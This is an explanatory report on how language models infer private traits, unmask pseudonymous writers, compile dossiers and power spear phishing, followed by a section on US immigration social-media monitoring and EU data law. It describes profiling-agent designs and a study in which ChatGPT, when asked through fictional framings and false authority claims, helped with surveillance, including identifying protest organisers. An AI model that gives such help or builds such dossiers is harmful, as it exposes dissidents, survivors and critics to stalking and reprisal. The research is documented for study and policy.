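| Model | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Share of those that were right | Wrong answers with at least 80% confidence, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
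| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2's stated confidence tends to be too low. About four fifths of its right answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and only about 7% of its answers below 25% were right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averages 43%, but only 5% of its answers are right, so its confidence is too high to be relied on.

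Like the precision of the matching attacks, Fable 5.2's 87% precision would fall if fewer of the authors were recognisable. If they were a tenth as likely to be recognised and the model still gave as many wrong names, only 40% of its confident answers would be right. The model might make fewer confident mistakes about authors it does not recognise, but an accuser would need to know that before relying on the 87%.

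Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a weak check on its answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 94 of those answers were wrong.

Wrong guesses also affect particular people, because a model can name only those it has learned about. When Piper submitted the progress report, ChatGPT named the writer Freddie deBoer and Gemini named Duncan Sabien. ChatGPT attributed her novel to the fantasy author K.J. Parker. A prolific writer can therefore be wrongly suspected of writing many texts by people no model knows.

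Suppose one of the forty nurses on the ward wrote the unsigned letter about missed breaks, only one of the forty has a well-known blog, and a model names the blogger. Suppose also that the model would name the blogger 70% of the time if the blogger had written the letter, and 5% of the time if any other nurse had, because the blogger is the only night nurse it can connect with the subject. If each nurse was equally likely to be the author before the guess, the probability that the blogger wrote the letter is now 0.70 / (0.70 + 39 × 0.05), or about 26%. That is up from 2.5%, but the guess is still probably wrong. If the model would wrongly name the blogger only 0.3% of the time, the probability would be about 86%.

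The case against the blogger therefore depends on how often the model gives the same name for letters by the other nurses. An employer could mistake a fluent explanation for evidence of that rate. Gemini 4 Argon checked factual claims in four models' explanations of ICML reviews and found support for 96% of those it could assess. But a true statement about the blogger's interests does not show that the blogger wrote the letter. The model's failure to name the other 39 nurses does not clear any of them either, since it would almost never name people it doesn't know.

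*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method closer to what a fair inquiry would need. A language model estimates the probability of a link between the disputed text and a candidate's known writings. An investigator could apply this method to all forty nurses and compare the results, if each of them had left some writing.

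## Inferring private facts and compiling personal dossiers

The owner of kettle_and_tern can remain anonymous and still reveal where they live, what they earn or how well they sleep. Attribute inference doesn't require a second account or a pool of candidates. A reader connects something a post implies to a fact found elsewhere, often in a public record that people don't think of as personal.

### Three posts and a district

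Suppose the owner lives in a harbour town with nine districts, and a stranger reads the ferry post from early March together with two later ones.

| Post | Public record | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 3 March, 07:38: "ferry cancelled again.. third time since sunday" | Service notices show three cancellations since Sunday at only one port | One town |
| Thu 19 March, 14:02: "bins still out. gulls having a party" | The council collects on Thursdays in three districts | Three districts |
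| Mon 23 March, 15:10: "power back after two hours.. gerald survived" | The power company lists one fault that afternoon, in one of the three | One district |

None of the posts names a place. The timestamps matter as much as the words, because the stranger can use them to work out which day's notices to check. The mention of Gerald, the sourdough starter, suggests that the power went off at home rather than at work.

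A mistake in any step can make the result wrong. The owner may keep Gerald at a partner's flat, or may have been complaining about someone else's bins. If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of being right, the inferred district will be right about 73% of the time. A fourth clue pointing to the same district would make the stranger more confident, and an account with years of posts usually contains one.

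A single remark can reveal where someone is if it refers to something local enough. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about always waiting for a hook turn, a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with Melbourne. GPT-4 correctly placed the commuter there without having to look up the term, as a person unfamiliar with it would.

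The harbour district is harder to keep private than the commuter's city because no single post reveals it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, call this kind of fact aggregated mosaic information, which can be inferred only by combining sources.

### One classifier for each trait

Before large language models, researchers had to collect texts labelled with a trait and train a model on them to infer that trait. According to Staab and colleagues, the main public source of such texts was PAN, a yearly competition whose collections, often of tweets, came with one to three labels per author, usually gender and age. Inferring location or political leaning required separate labelled collections. The depression classifiers by Wu and colleagues and by Bucur and colleagues, described earlier, were also built this way.

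A trained classifier can still be more accurate on a narrow question. Yu, Símon and Wilson, in *The Neighborhood* (2026), trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on several thousand labelled Reddit posts and compared it with GPT-4o, which received no training for the task. GPT-4o was right about gender 76% of the time, and RoBERTa 72%. On age, sorted into five bands, GPT-4o was right 41% of the time, and RoBERTa 66%. They tested GPT-4o on only 100 posts, so the small difference on gender means little, but the difference on age is probably real.

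They chose GPT-4o for their project anyway because it could infer traits for which no labelled data existed and explain its guesses, and when it got an age wrong it tended to pick a band closer to the right one. This flexibility changed the threat, because a stalker who wants to know about someone's marriage, debts or religion no longer has to find thousands of labelled examples of each.

### Eight attributes from Reddit comments

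Staab and colleagues used 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in communities where people tend to mention personal matters. They labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, recording age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income wherever the comments allowed. They could see which subreddit each comment came from and search the web for harder cases, whereas the models received only the text.

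GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched it 95.2% of the time. Smaller models did worse. Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download, reached 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost 1/100 as much as the human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

GPT-4's 85.5% is a share of the 1,066 labels the researchers were fairly sure of, not of everything there was to know about these people. That is about two labels per profile out of a possible eight. For the other six, the comments gave a careful human reader too little evidence. The labels are also interpretations of the comments that the users didn't confirm, so a user who lied about their age would have misled both the labeller and the model.

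Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could ask questions. It posed as friendly company while trying to find out where its partner lived, their age and their sex. For ethical reasons, the partner was another copy of GPT-4, playing a person instructed to reveal none of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot was right 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than simulated ones, but most users of companion apps haven't been told to keep these facts secret.

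### Four agents and one profile

Staab and colleagues gave the model all of a person's comments at once. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that this works badly on real accounts, where most posts contain nothing personal and the rest may contradict each other. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work between four language-model agents, modelled on police offender profiling. A strategist decides what to do next, a retriever collects ten posts at a time, an extractor lists what can be inferred from those posts, and a summariser compares the new inferences with the existing profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions. The system records the evidence for each inference and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

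The table compares the two methods on SynthPAI, a public collection of comments by 300 invented people whose attributes are known. The second column repeats GPT-4's results on the real Reddit profiles.

| Attribute | GPT-4 in one step, real profiles | GPT-4 in one step, invented people | GPT-4 in AutoProfiler, invented people | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler, invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
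| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Relationship | 91.5% | 79.2% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 75.6% | 78.9% |

Dividing the work among four agents instead of using one step raised GPT-4's accuracy by about nine points on average, while replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 in the one-step method raised it by two to three. The gain from the agents was largest for occupation, at more than 21 points, perhaps because people mention their work in passing across many posts.

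Du and colleagues then ran AutoProfiler on 250 real Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced 86 different inferences per user. In one synthetic example modelled on the real posts, a user reveals their height by wondering whether they will fit into a small sports car. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences and agreed with all of the 98% that had a confidence of 4 or 5. Like Staab and colleagues' labels, this agreement shows that a human reader would draw the same conclusions from the posts, but not that the conclusions are true.

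Fewer than 5% of users had posted an explicit identifier, and those who revealed sensitive things, such as illnesses and family troubles, tended to share less identifying information. This offers some protection, but one of the ten most identifiable users matched a single LinkedIn profile on location, occupation, education and gender alone, and AutoProfiler's profile of that person included a past family trauma.

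AutoProfiler took 30 seconds to profile a Twitter account with about 120 posts and cost 59 cents at GPT-4 prices. Du and colleagues estimated that a human profiler would need about an hour.

They acknowledge that the method is much less effective against people who seldom post. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that even brief activity can reveal a good deal. They invited more than 250 people to try a new social network, where every other user was a program, and afterwards showed those who consented a language model's guesses about them. The session, including questionnaires, took 18 minutes on average. The guesses were often accurate, even for people who described themselves as careful with their data, and became more accurate the more a person had liked, followed and commented. Participants had also filled in a profile, which gave the model more information than a username alone would.

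Images can also reveal private information. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, describes an April 2025 craze in which people uploaded photographs of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT and often got the correct location. According to the paper, only 5.8% of published research on privacy in language models addresses this kind of inference.

### A dossier for a hundred dollars

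All of these systems start from posts, but an investigator more often starts from a name and wants to find out the rest. Chen and colleagues built an agent that needs only a name and an affiliation, such as a university. It assembled a profile within ten minutes for under $3, and more than 90% of the facts in it were accurate. They describe the starting details as coming from places such as Google Scholar. Academics leave an unusually full public record, so the agent would probably find less about most other people for the same money.

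Paleka and colleagues went much further in December 2026. With ethical approval and each person's consent, they wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, lists among these sources social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which search the contents of past data leaks. The agent started from a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. An average dossier ran to 12,800 words with 12 photographs and cost about $100.

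Paleka and colleagues asked the volunteers to judge the dossiers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and answered.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 10 | 8.2 on average |
| Found at least one fact they thought very hard to discover | About 80% |
| Number of surprising findings | 11 (median) |
| Hours a person would need to produce the same | 30 (median) |
| Doubted that a specialist could produce it at all | 12% |
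| Thought disclosure could do serious harm | 27% |

Some findings came from combining harmless facts. The agent put together the timelines of one volunteer's two relationships and found they overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden. It worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. The volunteer wrote, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet". Another volunteer and her father had never mentioned each other online, but the dossier named him. The agent also inferred time zones from the timestamps on code changes, much as the sleep-hour methods described earlier do with posts.

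Volunteers can say whether a dossier is right, but most do not know how long an investigator would take to write one, so Paleka and colleagues also hired three professional private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, such as questions about their family, their relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

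| | Cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. With about 12 or 13 questions per person, the investigators cost roughly $41 per correct answer, and the agent cost a little over $2 on its $16 budget. Raising that budget to $70 produced about three more answers per person at nearly $19 each. These harder answers still cost less than half the investigators' average.

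The comparison favours the agent in some ways. Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult certain offline records, all of which are part of the job. Seven people is a small sample, and the volunteers had agreed to be investigated, which someone with a lot to hide might not do. But most people who might want a dossier on an ex-partner, a job applicant or a neighbour would never have paid for visits and interviews, and without the agent they would usually have had no investigation done.

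### Three claims in a hundred

According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. Antipov adds that a detailed check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the claims false and another 2% impossible to confirm or refute. The two figures are consistent because the dossiers are long. If each claim independently had a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims would contain at least one mistake 97% of the time, and a 12,800-word dossier could contain many more claims than that.

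Some of the mistakes were harmless, as when the agent found a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat and listed the cat as the volunteer's sister. But another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an error the volunteer thought could end a career. Of the false statements assessed for harm, 13% could have done serious damage. At these rates, a dossier of 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, one of which could hurt the person badly.

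A mistake of this kind is hard to spot because the claims around it are mostly correct. An employer who checks five claims in a dossier and finds them all correct will probably trust the sixth, but at a 3% error rate, five correct claims in a row are likely (86%) whether or not the sixth is correct. The subject could point out the mistake, but usually does not know the dossier exists.

### Messages written for one person

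Criminals can use a person's profile to write a message that the person is likely to believe, which is called spear phishing. In ordinary phishing, they send one message to thousands of people, hoping a few will click on a link or type in a password. A message to the owner of kettle_and_tern could instead concern the nurses' pay ballot and arrive at a quarter to eight in the morning, when the owner has just finished a night shift and is using their phone. If the owner then types a password into a fake login page, the criminals could take over the account in the way described earlier.

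Writing such messages used to take time, so criminals saved them for valuable targets. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2016, John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security company ZeroFOX presented a recurrent network that wrote them automatically. It started from topics in a Twitter user's timeline and generated a tweet addressed to that user, with a link attached. In a test on 90 users, between 30% and 66% clicked. Tweets suited the network because people expect them to be short and careless, and recurrent networks of that time could not write a convincing page of prose.

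Large language models removed that limit. In 2023 Julian Hazell used OpenAI's models to write personalised emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. Hazell did not send them, so the experiment did not test whether they would work.

Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested automated, personalised phishing on 101 people in 2024. Their system searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile and used it to compose an email. 54% of recipients clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. When a person checked and corrected the system's work, the figure was 56%. Generic phishing emails got 12%. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference between the system and the experts, but the gap between personalised and generic emails is too wide to be chance.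 For the attack to succeed, a victim who clicks must still hand over something of value.

Security companies report that criminals now have the same means. In *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, Huq and Sancho describe off-the-shelf AI tools that turn a person's LinkedIn posts, pictures and metadata into a profile an attacker can use. They work for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to stress the danger, but the cost figures from the academic studies support their account. At AutoProfiler's 59 cents per account, a criminal could profile everyone at a company of 1,000 people for about $600, without first deciding who was worth targeting.

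## Monitoring by governments and companies, and the law that applies

A government can order people to list their social-media accounts, whereas a criminal has to find them. On 11 February 2026 the US administration approved a plan to require applicants for immigration benefits, such as green cards, to give every social-media username they have used in the past five years. It expected about 3.5 million people a year to fill in the forms, including some US citizens who petition on someone else's behalf. These details come from a complaint filed by three labour unions with the help of the digital-rights group EFF (2026). The complaint gives only one side's account, but it quotes government cables, press releases and contracts that anyone can check.

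Applicants who answer the form honestly supply the links between people and accounts that the matching attacks described earlier try to infer. A list of names and usernames on this scale would also be well suited to training or testing a system that finds the accounts people leave off the form, although no such use has been documented.

### Visa and immigration screening

The State Department decides on visas. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides on green cards and citizenship. Both have widened their reviews of social media several times since early 2025.

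| Date | People affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Applicants to USCIS | Posts that officials consider antisemitic count against the applicant |
| June 2025 | Students and exchange visitors applying for visas | Applicants must make their profiles public |
| August 2025 | All visa holders, at least 55 million people | "Continuous vetting" after the visa is granted |
| December 2025 | Skilled workers applying for H-1B visas, and their dependants | Applicants must make their profiles public |
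| March 2026 | Green-card applicants | Officers receive examples of posts that should weigh heavily against approval |

The State Department's instructions to visa officers describe ordinary searching. In a cable of 18 June 2025, it told them to review an applicant's entire online presence, using search engines and any databases available to them, and to look for hostility towards American culture, government or institutions. In an earlier cable, it asked them to consider whether a private account might be a sign of evasiveness. USCIS counted 12,502 individual checks for "anti-American" views in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 34 a day, which an agency could do by hand.

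Software probably plays a larger part in monitoring people who already have visas. The complaint quotes an Axios report that the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" initiative used AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of students. What the AI did is not public. It may have searched for keywords, classified posts by opinion or summarised accounts for an official. When reporters asked in March 2025 how the government was finding people, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declined to explain "because obviously we're looking for more people".

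Sworn testimony at a Massachusetts trial in July 2025 described a less technical method. Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), said that many or most of the names his staff examined came from Canary Mission, a website where anonymous private individuals publish profiles of people they accuse of hating Israel or Jews. At least some of the people under investigation therefore came to the government's notice because strangers had already named them.

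John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified at the same trial that calling Israel an "apartheid state" could count as support for terrorism. He could not remember any concrete guidance to his staff on what antisemitism was. Without a definition of antisemitism, nobody can measure the error rate of a program or visa officer looking for it.

### The unions' lawsuit

In October 2025, the United Automobile Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued in federal court in Manhattan to stop the State Department and DHS from monitoring the posts of visa holders and legal residents and punishing views the agencies dislike (Bloomberg Government, *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech*, 2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists claims under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Administrative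 Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

The government's defence was mostly about whether the unions could sue at all. In the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), its lawyers argued that immigration statutes bar the court from hearing such cases and that the unions had not shown that the government was watching any particular member. They also questioned why the government would have needed to extend screening to more kinds of visa in December 2025 if, as the complaint alleged, it was already monitoring every visa holder in August.

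On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case go ahead (EFF, 2026). Lisa Femia, a lawyer for the unions, called the decision their first major ruling in the case (Femia, 2026, *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*). The court has yet to decide whether the government monitors everyone the unions say it does, and whether that monitoring is lawful.

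### Contracts and marketing

Federal spending records show what agencies have bought. The table includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), two DHS agencies with police powers. The contracts and descriptions come from the unions' complaint.

| Tool and maker | Recorded contracts | Described function | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet, ShadowDragon | ICE, $90,354 (2025); State, $48,500 (2025) | Searches more than 100 social networks | ICE |
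| Dataminr | State, $2.8 million (2025) | Reports on news and public posts | DHS |
| NexusXplore, OSINT Combine | CBP, $194,757 (2025) | Analyses public data for security risks | DHS |
| Tangles, Penlink | ICE, $2.3 million (2025) | Matches faces, analyses sentiment, keeps watch lists | 404 Media, a news site |
| ONYX, Fivecast | ICE, $4.2 million (2023); CBP, $215,541 (2025) | Tracks changes in a person's sentiment and emotion, rates risk | The maker |
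| Zignal Labs | ICE, five-year licence | Analyses over 8 billion posts a day | The maker |

A contract shows that an agency bought a tool, but not that the tool works or that staff use all of it. The tool descriptions also cover very different techniques. Searching a hundred networks for a name or username does not require a neural network. Sentiment analysis often uses one, but it classifies posts, for example as angry or pleased, just as the bot detectors described earlier classified accounts. No tool in the table is described as using user embeddings or any other method of recognising a person by writing style.

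Another product, Babel X, comes closer to deanonymisation. A user enters a detail about a person, such as a name, and receives a collection of information. Babel X can link people's posts to their Social Security numbers and locations, according to a CBP memo that Vice obtained and IAPP's *US CBP found to use AI tool to screen travelers, refugees, citizens* summarises. It presumably does this by matching names, phone numbers or email addresses across databases. Such matching can expose a pseudonymous account registered with a real phone number, however carefully its owner writes.

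CBP documents published in 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* describe ONYX, made by the Australian company Fivecast, as collecting public internet content in near real time and organising it so that analysts can find threats. In its sales material, Fivecast also promises to follow shifts in one person's emotions over time. A recurrent network could do something like that, but so could a program that counts angry words each week.

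DHS confirms in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that CBP uses natural language processing (software that handles human language) to analyse social media. An officer reviews the tool's output by hand, and DHS states that this output is never the sole basis for a decision. DHS also rates the tool "high-impact", which, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), means that its output is a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Nextgov counted 35 such uses in law enforcement at DHS in 2025.

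Human review is therefore the main safeguard, and it may be a weak one. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that people tend to defer to automated output. Officers also need to know how often a tool is wrong, but New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that only 16% of the AI uses that DHS had contracted out came with any information about performance. The people under review can't make up for this, because DHS does not tell them that AI was involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*.

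Real threats are rare, so most flags would be false. If one in 10,000 of the 55 million visa holders were dangerous, a tool that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about 5,000 correct flags and 550,000 false ones. An officer reviewing the flags would spend nearly all their time on harmless people, and might start to mistake their jokes for threats.

### A monitoring tool for China

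In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool meant to monitor social media for posts about human-rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They also wrote sales pitches for the tool and had ChatGPT analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts the case from OpenAI's report.

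Unlike the American evidence, the evidence here includes no contract, but it does include a record of what the developers typed. The record shows that somebody was building the tool and trying to sell it, and that the targets included dissidents abroad. It does not show that the tool worked, that a Chinese agency bought it, or that it could link a pseudonymous account to a person. Finding posts about a demonstration is a search by topic, and a reader can identify an organiser named in the announcement without a model.

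### Asking ChatGPT for help

Hussain tested how much help with surveillance an ordinary user could get from the same chatbot. The study, published in October 2026, used 110 requests in seven categories, including profiling individuals, inferring private traits and writing surveillance code. Half were plain requests, and the rest used known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, such as a fictional setting or a false claim of authority. Hussain sent them through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, without logging in, and coded every reply by hand.

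ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones. It helped with 12 of the 17 requests about targeting individuals and 11 of the 16 about inferring private traits. Of the 40 helpful replies to disguised requests, 35 neither mentioned legal or ethical problems nor suggested a less intrusive alternative. In one case it declined to help suppress political dissidents but then described how a government could identify protest organisers.

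These figures describe Hussain's list of requests, not the chance that ChatGPT will help a given stalker. Hussain developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT, and kept the kinds of trick that worked in a pilot. The list also includes jobs with lawful uses, such as monitoring delivery drivers for tiredness. The plain and disguised requests covered different tasks, so the seven extra successes don't measure what the tricks added. Most plain requests asked for a single paragraph, and a paragraph about linking records to find an address falls short of a finished dossier. OpenAI doesn't tell website users which model version they are using, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

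The study shows that the models did not normally refuse plain requests. A developer like those OpenAI banned would have got help, at least until OpenAI noticed what the account was doing.

### Wrong names and wrong consequences

The best-documented wrongful identifications come from facial recognition and from crowds. Hussain cites a Black man in the United States whom police arrested after a false facial match. In April 2013, Reddit users trying to identify the Boston Marathon bombers wrongly named Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month and had nothing to do with the attack. His family received a stream of hostile messages before he was found dead. Language models can now make the same kind of mistake. When Wen and Li's agents failed to identify the right person, they usually named someone else.

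Harm can also follow a correct identification, and a better matching algorithm would not prevent it. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student, had signed an article in a student newspaper that criticised her university's response to the war in Gaza. According to the complaint, a State Department official worried that she might be punished without evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism. The department revoked her visa anyway, and immigration agents arrested and detained her. An immigration judge later ended the deportation case because DHS had not proved its grounds.

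The accuracy figures understate the danger to dissidents and survivors of domestic abuse. Suppose someone has fled a violent partner and opened a new account under a new name. The partner already knows the survivor's hobbies, spelling mistakes, family jokes and working hours, and so starts with a better profile than most of the attackers in the experiments had. The partner also doesn't need 90% precision, because a list of ten accounts that includes the survivor's is short enough to read in an evening. If the survivor's account mentions a local detail such as a ferry, finding it may also reveal which town they live in.

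### What people stop saying

The unions surveyed their members about the government's monitoring. In a statement on the lawsuit, EFF reported what share of the respondents who knew about the programme said they had changed their social-media activity because of it.

| Union | All respondents | Respondents who were not US citizens |
|---|---|---|
| United Automobile Workers | Over 60% | Over 80% |
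| Communications Workers of America | Over 30% | Over 40% |

Members said they had stopped posting, deleted posts or closed accounts, most often to avoid criticising the administration. Some stayed away from rallies, and one did not report a claim for unpaid wages. The survey probably overstates the effect across the membership, because it came from the plaintiffs, people with strong feelings were more likely to answer, and the percentages leave out members who had not heard of the monitoring. The gap between citizens and noncitizens is more informative, because both groups answered the same survey and noncitizens, who had more to lose, changed their behaviour more.

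In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney measured behaviour directly by counting visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in June 2013. Visits fell immediately, by a statistically significant amount. The study concerned reading, which carries less risk than posting, and the readers had no particular reason to think anyone was watching them. The requirement for visa applicants to make their profiles public is a much more direct warning.

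The government's lawyers used this behaviour against the unions. One union member with a pending citizenship application had made one account private and deleted another. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York replied that the rule requiring public profiles had not harmed this person, since they had done the opposite of what it demands. That may be a fair legal point, but the member's actions are still clear evidence that the programme led somebody to withdraw from public discussion.

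Private individuals can produce the same fear without the state's help. Canary Mission's profiles existed long before immigration officials used them. Compiling such profiles now takes less effort, because an AI agent can produce a long dossier on a named person for about a hundred dollars. A person with a grudge can afford one dossier, and a small group of activists could afford one for every member of a local committee.

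### Reasons to monitor

Some monitoring protects the people whose posts it examines. COMPA had to compare millions of ordinary users' tweets with their past habits to find hijacked accounts, and most of those users would presumably have approved. Wikipedia's volunteers look for one editor behind several accounts because such an editor can fake a consensus. Banning a harasser achieves little if the harasser returns under another name. In all these cases the platform can act against an account without learning who owns it.

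Investigators have a stronger reason to identify users in fraud and trafficking cases. One person may run dozens of advertisements under different usernames, and a repeated phrase can connect them when phone numbers change. Victims of trafficking often can't report the crime, so a link between two advertisements may be the only lead. The research on darknet sellers described earlier had a similar purpose.

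Even the case against surveillance owes something to monitoring. OpenAI discovered the Chinese tool because it was examining how people used ChatGPT.

A credible threat is the clearest justification for searching by writing style. If an anonymous account announces an attack on a school, police have good reason to find out who wrote the post. They can begin with pupils and staff, check the top few matches against phone records or witnesses, and abandon a wrong lead within hours. The visa programme instead begins with 55 million people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, and looks for opinions that might justify action against them. The same software could serve both purposes, but errors would be far more common in the visa search. They would also be much harder to disprove, because a person can show that they were elsewhere on the day of a crime but has no similar way to prove how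 they feel about America.

Supporters of screening could answer that missing one terrorist would do so much harm that many false flags are worth it, but they would need evidence that screening finds terrorists who would otherwise get through. In 2017, the DHS inspector general reported that the department's early pilot programmes lacked clear criteria for judging whether social-media screening worked.

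### One critic under European law

Suppose an employee of a public hospital posts from the pseudonymous account kettle_and_tern that their ward ran a night shift with half its nurses missing. To find out who wrote the post, the hospital gives a language model the account's posting history and the work emails of the ward's forty nurses, and the model returns a name. How the law treats this depends heavily on where the hospital is.

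In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a court considers the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Whether data is personal therefore depends partly on how hard it is to identify someone in practice. When identifying the writer of a few unsigned posts took an investigator thirty hours, the GDPR might not have applied to a stranger who held them. As identification becomes easier, the same posts become personal data for more of the people who hold them.

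The Court of Justice of the EU refined this test on 4 September 2025 in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. The court decided three points that bear on posting histories:

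- An opinion relates to the person who expresses it, because it is a product of that person's thinking.
- Coded data is not personal data for everybody. It depends on whether the particular holder has reasonable means of identifying the people behind the codes.
- The SRB held the key, so it had to tell people at the time of collection that their comments might go to Deloitte, whatever the comments were in Deloitte's hands.

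The case arose under the data rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The ruling leaves little doubt that the GDPR applies to the hospital, even though the account has no name on it. The posts are opinions, and the hospital has the staff list, the rotas and forty samples of writing.

The hospital then needs a legal basis. Private companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", but a public authority can't do so when carrying out its tasks. It has to show that the search is necessary for a task the law gives it. Running a safe ward is such a task, but the hospital can count the nurses on a shift without knowing who complained. The hospital would have a better case if the account's owner had published a patient's records.

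The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, interests, behaviour or location. A model that infers from someone's posts that they work night shifts and live near the ferry clearly does this. A program that only compares two writing styles arguably does not, but it still processes personal data and needs a legal basis.

The GDPR gives some inferences stronger protection by generally prohibiting processing that reveals political opinions, health or trade-union membership, subject to a list of exceptions. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to sensitive facts that a reader can deduce indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. The owner of kettle_and_tern once reposted a union reminder about a pay ballot, so linking the account to a nurse's name may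 also reveal that the nurse belongs to a union.

The hospital would probably rely on an exception for facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The owner could reply that the repost came from a pseudonymous account, and that no nurse had published anything about union membership under their own name. The owner seems to have the better argument, because the hospital would be creating the sensitive fact by linking the account to a nurse.

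The GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. Having a manager sign off on the decision may not avoid this rule. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A disciplinary hearing that simply adopted the model's answer would be open to the same objection.

Police in EU countries follow a separate directive, which allows them to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary. Neither law covers national security work. More of the EU's data rules therefore apply to a hospital manager searching for a critic than to an intelligence agency.

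### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules about AI systems, and since February 2025 it has prohibited a short list of uses. None of them plainly covers the hospital's search. The Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, but the hospital isn't predicting a crime. It also bans using biometric data to sort people by political opinion or union membership. Biometric data includes some behavioural characteristics, and typing rhythm might count as one, but a habit of writing two dots is much less likely to. The ban on social scoring could apply if the hospital rated all its staff on their private posts and treated those with low scores badly at work.

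Besides its prohibitions, the Act defines a category of high-risk systems, which it allows under conditions. These include AI that monitors workers' behaviour, AI that police use to profile people during investigations, and AI that helps officials assess visa applications. Providers must test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies generally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such systems.

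These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them, to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and to December 2027 for uses like these. Until then, the hospital's critic depends mainly on the GDPR for protection. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security.

### The same critic in the United States

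If the nurse works at a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the protections come from several separate sources, because the United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR.

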